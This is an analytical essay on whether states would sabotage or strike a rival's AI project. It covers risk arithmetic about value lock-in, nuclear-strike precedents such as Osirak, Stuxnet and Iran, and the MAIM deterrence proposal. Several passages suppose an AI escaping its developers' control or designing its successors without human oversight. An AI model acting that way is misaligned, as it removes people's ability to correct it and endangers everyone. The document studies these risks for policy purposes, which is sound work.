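The rival's values matter a lot. In the middle column, a challenger that considers them disastrous will accept about 11 times as much risk as one that considers them a bit disappointing. But the probability that the project produces a sovereign AI matters almost as much. A challenger that puts it at only 10 percent should accept less than a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, even if it thinks the rival's world would be as bad as a nuclear war.

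The table doesn't separate the effect of bad values from the effect of permanence. To separate them, suppose the rival's rule would be as bad as catastrophe for as long as it lasted. Suppose also that a human dictator would rule for 30 years before the open contest resumed, while a sovereign AI would rule forever. If the challenger discounts the future by 3 percent a year, the dictator's 30 years account for 60 percent of the total value it places on the future. With a 50 percent chance that the project succeeds, the challenger should accept a risk of about 15 percent to stop the dictator and 29 percent to stop the AI, so permanence roughly doubles its tolerance for risk.

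For a challenger that discounts the future by only 0.1 percent a year, 30 years make up 3 percent of the future's total value. It should accept a risk of only 0.6 percent to stop the dictator, but it should still accept 29 percent to stop the AI, nearly 50 times as much.

Permanence therefore greatly changes the case for striking mainly for people who care about the distant future. Philosophers who write about lock-in tend to care about it much more than the governments that would decide whether to strike. Leaders who worry about the next few decades already have most of their reasons to strike if they expect an ordinary dictatorship to last that long.

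The illustration also treats catastrophe as permanent. Someone who looks centuries ahead may conclude that humanity would recover from a nuclear war but not from lock-in. If the challenger rates a catastrophe at 0.3 instead of 0, to allow for recovery, the highest risk it should accept to prevent the worst lock-in rises from 29 percent to 62 percent. This use of the argument is frightening because it makes a nuclear war look like a setback. It also depends on guessing that the values would be permanent and that the survivors would recover. Nobody can check either guess in advance, and a government that guessed wrong could not undo the war.

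### Enmity and "Better dead than Red"

An older model has a payoff similar to v. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI first, 1−e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes an AI disaster, where e is the level of "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. So v is 1−e, and the three rows of the table correspond to enmities of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.

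Nobody attacks anybody in their model. Enmity does its damage by making the teams careless. Suppose that there are two teams, and that a team could make up for the largest possible gap in ability by dropping all its precautions. If neither team knows how able either of them is, their formulas give no risk of disaster at an enmity of 0.5 and a 50 percent risk at an enmity of 1. If both know both teams' abilities, the risks are 42 and 67 percent. (The effect of information is awkward for anyone who wants to deter by sabotage, since a challenger has to know how far the leader has got before it can decide whether to strike.)

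A team that hates the thought of its rival winning could race more recklessly or attack, and a government might well do both. *Information Hazards in AI Races* explicitly links technology races to preventive attacks, but the motive there is also relative power, which a state would care about even if it had no objection to its rival's values.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that preferred an AI disaster to a rival's triumph. In the strike illustration, these enmities correspond to a value of v below zero, and the risk worth accepting rises quickly as v falls. With a 50 percent chance that the project succeeds, a challenger that rates the rival's world at −0.4 should accept a 55 percent risk of catastrophe. At −0.8, leaving the project alone is worth no more than a catastrophe, so the challenger should strike however dangerous it is.

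Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. They suggest that similar thinking could lead officials in an AI race to tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control of their own AI if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought the makers of the first atomic bomb should accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

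The passage is about the risks that racing states would take with their own projects. It doesn't explain why a challenger would strike, and the fear it describes is of losing to a rival, whatever values the rival might give an AI. Still, the slogan fits a strike at least as well as a race, because it was originally about choosing between an enemy's victory and a war.

A government wouldn't have to believe "Better dead than Red" to take terrible risks. In the illustration, with a 50 percent chance that the project succeeds, the challenger should accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe as soon as it rates the rival's world below about 0.45. It could give that rating and still think life under the rival would be well worth living. But people who shouted the slogan generally did not act on it. The United States lived with communist governments in Moscow and Beijing for decades without starting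 a nuclear war to remove them, which suggests that governments will accept less risk for the sake of values than such slogans imply.

Enmity can also change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Any of these would raise v and so weaken the case for a strike, without slowing the leader's project or making it easier to sabotage.

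### The leader's stakes rise too

If an AI could permanently fix its builder's values, the leader also has more to gain. A leader that sincerely believes in its values will think locking them in would be one of the best things anyone has ever done, so it will be harder to deter.

Suppose the leader can either hold back along with everyone else, an outcome it rates at 0.8, or go ahead with its project. If it goes ahead and a rival disables the project, it gets an outcome it rates at 0.7. If nobody disables the project, it wins. A leader that rates victory at 0.85, only slightly better than mutual restraint, will hold back if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above one-third. If it rates victory at 1, that threshold rises to two-thirds.

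The threat therefore has to be much more reliable in the cases where the challenger most wants to make it. The leader would also spend more on protecting the project and would probably retaliate harder, making sabotage less likely to work and catastrophe more likely. If the leader's precautions cut s from 0.4 to 0.2, a challenger facing even odds of the worst lock-in should accept at most a 17 percent risk of catastrophe, down from 29 percent. Higher stakes make it more likely that a threat will fail and that the challenger will have to decide whether to carry it out, but it isn't obvious that they make a strike more likely to be rational.

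Fear of losing control of its AI, however, makes the leader easier to deter. The calculation so far assumes that the AI does what the leader wants. If the leader rates victory at 1 but sees a 10 percent chance that the AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, a 50 percent chance of sabotage is enough to deter it. If it puts the chance of escape at 20 percent, going ahead is worth no more than mutual restraint even without a threat of sabotage, so the slightest chance of sabotage is enough.

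*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the common assumption that pausing work on superintelligence goes against a state's self-interest. But restraint is worth 0.8 to the leader only if it believes that its rivals are also holding back. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that such a ban was unfeasible, and pointed out that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If such doubts about rivals lower the value of restraint from 0.8 to 0.75, a leader that rates victory at 1 goes ahead unless its chance of being disabled is above five-sixths.

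### Do values add anything to the fear of conquest?

Three objections remain even if a sovereign AI would be permanent and sabotage would work.

A challenger may fear that nobody will control the leader's AI, in which case the values the leader meant to give it are irrelevant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would permit narrowly targeted airstrikes on rogue projects as a last resort, after all diplomacy had failed. The draft makes no exception for projects with attractive values, and its notes say that the threat must hold even against builders who wrongly believe their superintelligence would be beneficial.

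In the strike illustration, suppose a successful project has an even chance of producing an AI that escapes control, and that an escape is as bad as catastrophe. A challenger that finds the rival's values only mildly disappointing should now accept a risk of 14 percent, up from 2.6 percent. One that finds them very bad should accept 24 percent, up from 19 percent. The difference between the risks the two should accept shrinks as escape becomes more likely, and disappears if escape is certain.

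An observer could tell these motives apart by whether the challenger continues its own AI project. A government that fears uncontrolled AI should stop its own work too, but one that objects to the rival's values has strong reason to continue.

A strike might also hand victory to someone worse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects were never going to win, but if a strike removed a careful leader, a careless competitor might come first. Suppose the competitors left after successful sabotage make the contest worth only 0.4. A challenger that rates the rival's world at 0.2, and gives the project even odds, should then accept a risk of about 7 percent instead of 19. Unless the challenger is in second place itself, it could easily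 focus on how much it dislikes the leader and forget to ask who is next in line.

The objection most relevant to states is that conquest may already be the worst outcome they can imagine. A government that expects a rival to overthrow it has probably set v close to zero before considering the AI's values. If it rates conquest by human rulers at 0.05 and permanent rule by a hostile AI at 0, lock-in raises its tolerance for risk from 26 to 29 percent, and no real government could measure its own attitudes that precisely. Fixed values would strengthen the case for striking much more for a government that considered the rival's world worse than annihilation, but such governments seem to be rare.

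Lock-in should matter more to people who face no threat of conquest. A close ally of the United States has little reason to fear an American invasion, and it might rate a few decades of American dominance at 0.7. If that dominance were permanent, and later generations could never vote to leave, it might rate the outcome at 0.4. The risk the ally should accept to prevent American dominance would then rise from 2.6 percent to 12 percent. The same could be true of neutral countries, religious movements, or engineers inside the project. Fixed values probably do more to give the leader's friends a new motive than to strengthen its enemies' existing ones, though most of those friends could not strike the leader's data centres, and some rely on the leader for their own defence.

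## What have states done when a rival neared a decisive weapon?

No government has openly attacked an AI project to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear weapons programmes, where governments also had to decide whether to strike before a rival finished a weapon they feared.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann's later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on countries that did not yet have the bomb. Most took place during wars that began for other reasons. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, Allied bombers set its production back by a few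 months in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water away in 1944. In the 1980s Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Fuhrmann found only a handful of bombings outside such wars.

Governments have also planned attacks and then dropped them. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor during the crisis of 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked Washington to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but got no encouragement. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the North Korean crisis of 1994, later said that American officials had been "prepared to risk a war". A diplomatic deal ended that crisis for a while, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

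According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, a state is more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when the two have fought before, when the other country is highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy goals differ. Past violent conflict was a statistically significant predictor at the 1 percent level. Other researchers got the same figure when they reran the analysis with the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified their cases. Fuhrmann adds that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons had an undemocratic target, although democracies such as Britain, France and India also built bombs. Israel didn't attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

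The evidence on whether fear of the consequences deters attacks is harder to interpret. In a working version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. Yet officials often gave those reasons for holding back. India feared condemnation if it bombed Kahuta, and US officials thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. Such fears may stop governments from launching a strike but not from planning one. A dataset that includes abandoned plans as well as attacks could easily obscure that difference.

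### Two programmes the United States left alone

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States could have attacked the Soviet nuclear programme without risking nuclear retaliation, but it knew very little about the programme. The Soviets first tested a bomb in August 1949. About three weeks later, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first test.

Some prominent Americans then wanted to strike before the Soviet arsenal grew. In 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to force other countries to cooperate for peace. The general who headed the Air War College told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech and the Air Force suspended the general. By the end of 1954 the Eisenhower administration's official policy also rejected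 preventive war.

An American attack might have missed some of the Soviet bombs, and it would have given the Red Army a reason to march into Western Europe. The United States could instead build a much bigger arsenal and threaten to use it. Soviet power grew over years, so a mistake made in 1949 could still be corrected later.

The United States came closer to striking China. Burr and Richelson (2000) traced the planning through declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. John F. Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. An official recalled him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out China's few nuclear facilities. His administration drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a commando raid with Taiwanese officials. It also asked Moscow for help, but Khrushchev refused. McGeorge Bundy,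 Kennedy's national security adviser, later described all this as just talk, but the documents show he was in charge of it.

The United States had spy planes and satellites over China but wrongly assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, as every other nuclear power had. The device China tested on 16 October 1964 used highly enriched uranium. A raid to cut off China's plutonium supply could have started a war without stopping the bomb.

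By then a State Department official named Robert Johnson had concluded, in a study finished in late 1963, that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia because the United States would remain far stronger. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his advice that "present policies require no change". The title overstates Johnson's influence. Burr and Richelson also mention the coming presidential election and Moscow's continued refusal to take part, and Bundy remained attracted to force after reading the study. Still, Johnson had asked what China could do with a bomb, a question the strike's planners had not examined thoroughly.

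Johnson's argument would be less reassuring to an official who feared a rival's decisive AI advantage. It relied on American superiority surviving the Chinese test, whereas a rival's decisive advantage would by definition end any superiority the official's own state had. Someone trying to reassure that official might instead have to argue that the advantage would not be decisive, and AI experts still disagree about that.

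### Osirak and the reactor in Syria

Israel knew where Iraq's main nuclear facility, the Osirak reactor, was. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was responsible for checking that Iraq did not divert material from it. This did not reassure Israel, and in June 1981 its air force destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, said that if Saddam Hussein had got his bombs, "this country and this people would have been lost".

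Scholars disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Those who think it did can point out that Iraq lost the centrepiece of its nuclear programme and still had no bomb ten years later, when it went to war with an American-led coalition. Fuhrmann thinks there is evidence that past strikes delayed their targets' programmes, and cites *Attacking the Atom*, which he wrote with Kreps.

Richard Betts argued in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) that there was no evidence the raid on Osirak delayed Iraq's nuclear programme, and that it may have sped the programme up. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, is also sceptical. The critics point out that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to do so. After the raid, Saddam put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret.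 American bombers missed some of the resulting facilities in the 1991 Gulf War because, as Fuhrmann notes, the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

Both sides could be partly right. The raid closed one route to a bomb, though Iraq might not have managed to use it, and gave Saddam a reason to pursue another faster. The critics have better evidence about his resolve, because Iraq did run a large secret programme. Any estimate of the delay depends on what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, which nobody can know. Iraq's programme finally ended after the country lost the 1991 war and had to let inspectors dismantle what the bombing had missed.

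In September 2007, Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at al Kibar that was not yet running. North Korea had been helping Syria build it. Israel had first asked George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. He thought the mission would be easy for the Air Force but feared "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning, so Israel did it alone. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and few governments complained. Syria is not known to have restarted the programme, so the attack seems to have stopped it rather than delayed it. Israel did not officially admit responsibility until 2018, and its silence probably made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

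Fuhrmann explains that Iraq and Syria were unusually easy targets. Each had one main facility, neither was close to having a bomb, and Israel had an air force that could reach them.

### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Iran had several nuclear facilities, some of them underground, and its enemies tried sabotage before bombing. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz while the operators' instruments showed normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially confirmed a role. The attackers knew a great deal about the plant, which international inspectors visited regularly.

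Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet ruined about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Guesses about how long this delayed Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to about two years. The sabotage did not weaken Iran's resolve, and by late 2013 the country had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. But Stuxnet did avoid a war, and for some time the Iranians may have blamed bad machines for the failures. Stuxnet is the best precedent for covert sabotage of an AI project, but a modest one. The attackers had years to study equipment that did the same thing every day, whereas AI developers constantly change their systems.

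In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants. Before the attack, outsiders knew more about Iran's nuclear material than Kennedy knew about China's. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

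After the attack, inspectors knew much less. Iran refused to let them into the bombed sites. The UN nuclear agency could no longer say how large the stockpile was or where it was, the Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, a Romanian report by Mediafax that draws on Reuters, says the agency still could not tell whether the plant contained any nuclear material.

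In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) also quotes an American intelligence chief's testimony that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme. So the attack set those sites back at least 16 months, much longer than many sceptics of bombing would have predicted. The missing uranium makes it impossible to say how long Iran would now need to build a bomb.

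Despite the earlier success, the United States went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. Donald Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, though most experts thought it was years away from one. His secretary of state also gave other reasons, including Iran's missiles and drones, so fear of the bomb may not explain the whole war. The return to war resembles the slide from repeated sabotage into a larger war that Powell's work suggests. By October Trump was talking about further strikes.

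Iran seems more determined to build a bomb, though it has not announced a decision to do so. The war killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* cites a New York Times report that American intelligence agencies think his son and successor, Mojtaba, wants a bomb more than his father did. In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint the leader, called for Iran to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An analysis in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor*, treats this as the clearest sign of a change but stresses that nobody has made a final decision.

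However, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's national security council, said in September that the late leader's ruling still held and that nuclear doctrine had not changed, according to the news agency Report (*Iran says US, Israeli actions could justify withdrawal from NPT*, 2026). The German broadcaster DW cites analysts who think Iran gains more by threatening to leave the treaty than it would by leaving. A government that wanted leverage would make many of the same speeches as one that had decided to build a bomb.

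The threat of attack changed how Iran built its facilities well before 2025. Mohammad Eslami, its nuclear chief, says in The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) that Iran built underground because the United States and Israel threatened to attack. He has an interest in blaming them, but his explanation makes sense, because the attack on Iraq's reactor had already shown the danger of building in the open.

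### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The war in 2026 also included what is believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centres. In early March Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Drones hit the two in the Emirates directly and one landed near the Bahrain site, according to an Amazon statement that Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Iran's revenge*. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage.

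Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software stopped working for customers across the region. At first the disruption looked limited, partly because Amazon designs its services to survive the loss of a single data centre. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. Its service in Bahrain was disrupted again after drone attacks later in March. Repairs were slow, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) found 37 services in the Emirates still listed as disrupted at the end of April. The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war* reported that Amazon's cloud regions in both countries were then unable to support customer applications.

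*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American military ran some work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that used Anthropic's Claude. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain facility to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon would not comment on the claim, and nobody has established whether the attacks interrupted any American military computing.

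But Iran was already at war, and its stated concern was what the data centres were doing for the enemy at the time, much as an army might bomb a railway because it carries troops. It was not trying to stop the United States from gaining a decisive AI advantage. Destroying the three facilities would hardly have slowed the development of more powerful AI, most of which happened elsewhere.

About a month later Iran came a little closer to attacking AI development itself when it threatened, but did not attack, a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, part of a planned AI campus. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran had also named Microsoft, Google, Boeing and other American companies as possible targets. The length of that list suggests that Iran wanted to put pressure on the United States wherever it could,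 and that the AI facility happened to be a valuable target.

The attacks show that a state at war will bomb American-owned data centres in a third country, and that cheap drones can disable them for months. They don't show whether a state would start a war to do so, or how the United States would respond to such an attack in peacetime.

### Which cases never make the list?

The nuclear record probably makes attacks look more effective than they would be against a typical target. Governments attacked Osirak in Iraq and al Kibar in Syria partly because those attacks were likely to work, and they left better-protected programmes alone.

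If Debs and Monteiro are right that the prospect of an attack can stop a programme before it starts, the list of attacks may also leave out some of the best results of threats. Reactors that countries decided not to build are harder for historians to count than the ones Israel bombed. If threats prevented many reactors, they have worked better than the list suggests.

Secrecy hides other cases. Historians did not document Kennedy's interest in attacking China until 1988, 25 years after the discussions. Governments may have considered other strikes that remain classified. Covert sabotage is even harder to count, because the victim of a successful operation may blame its own engineers. Outsiders learned about Stuxnet because it spread to computers far from Natanz. More successful operations, as well as failed ones, could remain unknown.

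Wartime cases such as Britain's attacks in Norway and Iraq's attacks on Bushehr provide almost no evidence about whether a government would break the peace to stop a weapon. A country at war already faces much of the harm and risk that starting a war would bring, so one more bombing raid adds relatively little. Only the peacetime cases provide direct evidence, and there are too few of them for precise statistical conclusions.

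### What carries over to AI?

The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, which is the best reason to doubt that one of them would openly bomb another's AI project. Countries have considered attacking nuclear facilities in nuclear-armed states but have almost never done it. The Soviet Union considered striking China's facilities in 1969 but did not. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The missiles missed by a long way. The United States was already bombing Iraq, so Iraq had less to lose than a government at peace.

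The attackers were also usually stronger than their targets. Israel could beat Iraq and Syria, and the United States was vastly stronger than China in 1964. In the AI scenario, the challenger is behind, at least in AI, and would be attacking a leader that can probably hit back harder. When weaker countries wanted to attack stronger ones, they mostly looked for help or gave up. Libya sought help to bomb Dimona in revenge for Osirak, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested. Covert sabotage might tempt a weaker challenger more than an open attack would, since it requires less military strength and the challenger could deny it.

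A nuclear programme leaves physical evidence. It needs uranium and either a reactor or an enrichment plant, and inspectors with access can weigh the material it produces. Large AI data centres are also easy to see, but their purpose is harder to judge, and algorithms leave no material for inspectors to measure. American analysts misjudged China's bomb and lost track of Iraq's programme even with physical evidence, so a government should expect to make worse mistakes about AI.

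Past attackers cared about the character of the government that was getting the bomb, but mainly as a clue to what it would do with the weapon. Autocracies were more likely to be attacked, and the United States would never have bombed Britain's nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. Brent Scowcroft, an American national security adviser, thought Saddam's erratic behaviour made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous. Begin feared that Iraq would kill Israelis, which was reason enough to attack without also fearing that it would impose its ideology on their distant descendants.

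The nuclear cases therefore give little support to the idea that hatred of a rival's values is enough to make a state strike. They are a poorer guide to lock-in, because nobody expected a nuclear weapon to settle a rivalry permanently. Washington could accept the Chinese bomb and still deter China the following year. A government that believed a rival's AI would leave it unable to deter anyone would not have that option, and none of the nuclear cases shows what a government does in that position.

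## What does the proposal for deterrence by mutual sabotage say?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a government would disable a rival's AI project before it left that government unable to deter anyone. They want the expectation of such sabotage to serve as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Officials in Washington were likely to hear about the proposal because Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. MAIM is part of a broader strategy that includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

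### Why would rivals not sit still?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a superintelligence would threaten the challenger's survival whether or not the leader kept control of it. The challenger can therefore treat the project as a threat without working out which outcome is more likely. This gives it a stronger motive than fear of conquest or fear of an uncontrolled AI would alone, although both fears assume that the project will produce an overwhelmingly powerful AI.

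A leader's promise to use its AI peacefully would not be enough to reassure its rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. This is the commitment problem again, though they treat it as obvious and don't derive it.

The challenger also needs a way to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the biggest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, that most AI labs have remarkably lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. The leader could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it wanted for research.

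Some critics, including Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis, doubt that governments have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies and military hackers need very little reason to break into a rival's technology, because doing so is their job even when the stakes are low. This seems right about preparations but is less convincing about attacks, since Kennedy's officials made plenty of plans to strike China's nuclear facilities and never carried them out.

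### Which project would trigger sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues direct MAIM's threat of sabotage at "destabilizing" projects, not at every company with a large data centre. Their clearest example is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja would consider sabotage clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI without human help.

They give two reasons for drawing the line there. The first is that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close, which is their answer to critics who point out that American and Chinese AI are only months apart. The second is that people would be supervising the AI least during a recursion, which makes it a plausible way to lose control of the AI. They say even the leader's allies would have reason for grave concern.

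Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as evidence that companies expect a recursion. Both men's companies benefit if investors believe them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that a government can't stake its security on the hope that Amodei and Altman are wrong. This caution is reasonable, but it would also justify acting on quite weak evidence, which is how Debs and Monteiro explain mistaken wars.

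The trigger doesn't depend on the leader's values, so starting a recursion would set it off even if those values were admirable. A leader with terrible values could avoid it by building a sovereign AI slowly, with people doing part of the research. A challenger whose real objection was to its rival's values would therefore find that MAIM forbids some projects it could accept and permits others it would hate.

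### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of responses, from the least violent to the most:

1. **Espionage.** The challenger finds out what the leader is building and how far it has got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, so that the AI turns out worse than its developers expected. Stuxnet is the model here.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The challenger disrupts a data centre or its power supply and no longer tries to hide that an attack has taken place.
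4. **Physical attacks on data centres.** Some leaders might consider these if everything else had failed, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** In dire circumstances, the challenger threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The escalation ladder gives a worried challenger options short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. It would have more reason to be patient if it believed the lower rungs worked.

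### What is each stabilising measure for?

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff could easily go wrong if left alone. Someone might mistake a limited attack for the start of a war, or destroy the wrong data centre. They propose several measures, each meant to prevent a different accident.

*Clear ladders* are meant to prevent misunderstandings. During the Cold War, the superpowers tried to work out the steps that might lead to a nuclear launch. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to do the same for sabotage, so that each side knows the other is willing to disable its AI projects and doesn't mistake a cyberattack on one of them for the start of a wider attack. They also want states to get better at cyberattacks, so that a state that decides to sabotage a rival's project doesn't have to use missiles.

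*Remote data centres* are meant to protect civilians. The superpowers put many of their missile silos far from big cities, and a state that did the same with its largest AI facilities would keep attacks on them away from its cities. However, the attacks on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf did much of their harm by interrupting banking and payments, and bombing a remote data centre would still disrupt the banks that rely on it.

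*Transparency* is meant to deal with that problem by letting challengers tell a recursion from an ordinary commercial service, so that they can leave the commercial service alone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed planes fly over their territory to look for military build-ups. The threat of sabotage would itself give a leader a reason to let inspectors in, to protect its data centres.

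*Verification* means checking what a leader declares. An inspector who learned enough to be sure might also learn the leader's secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying. They admit this is speculative. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention ways of confirming where chips are, and describe the results of later work on verification as early but promising.

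Hendrycks and Khoja also advise the leader against hardening its facilities in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. There is a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will be temporary and give countries time to proceed together with a slower recursion, under international supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits. The countries could divide money and medicines in almost any proportion, but if they were building a sovereign AI, they would also have to agree on what values it should have, and MAIM offers no method for reaching that agreement.

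### A forecast and a piece of advice

MAIM is partly a forecast that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whatever anyone recommends, and partly advice about how to make this less dangerous. Writers on both sides of the debate conflate the two. Delaney, writing for IAPS, restated the argument as a forecast that countries would forcibly stop their rivals. But the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, has published a statement urging policymakers to implement the strategy, which suggests that states might not do so otherwise.

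The meaning of "MAIM" has also changed. The original paper claims that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja called the default "unstructured preemption" and used MAIM for the more stable arrangement that governments could build from it. The later usage is clearer because it separates the forecast from the advice, and either could be right without the other.

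The arguments about motive, broken promises, vulnerable data centres and alert spies support the forecast by making it likely that a frightened government would at least consider sabotage. They don't show that inspections or a clearer escalation ladder would calm anyone. For that claim, Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on the Cold War, when the superpowers reduced some dangers by talking about them, and on the general point that people make fewer mistakes when they know what their opponents are doing.

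Some of the advice is good even if the forecast is doubtful. A government that thought sabotage unlikely would still be sensible to talk to its rivals about red lines and keep its largest data centres away from cities. But preparing an arsenal of cyberattacks, or leaving one's own project exposed, makes sense only if sabotage is a real prospect anyway. If states would otherwise have left each other's projects alone, as they did with most nuclear programmes, the advice would lead them to do something dangerous.

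Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues warned that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold warned about sudden breakthroughs that catch rivals off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both could happen, but point out that they could also happen without MAIM.

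This is a fair reply to those two warnings, but it doesn't answer the worry that a popular doctrine of sabotage would make sabotage more common. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, and they welcome the change. They argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it is self-defence and can be proportionate.

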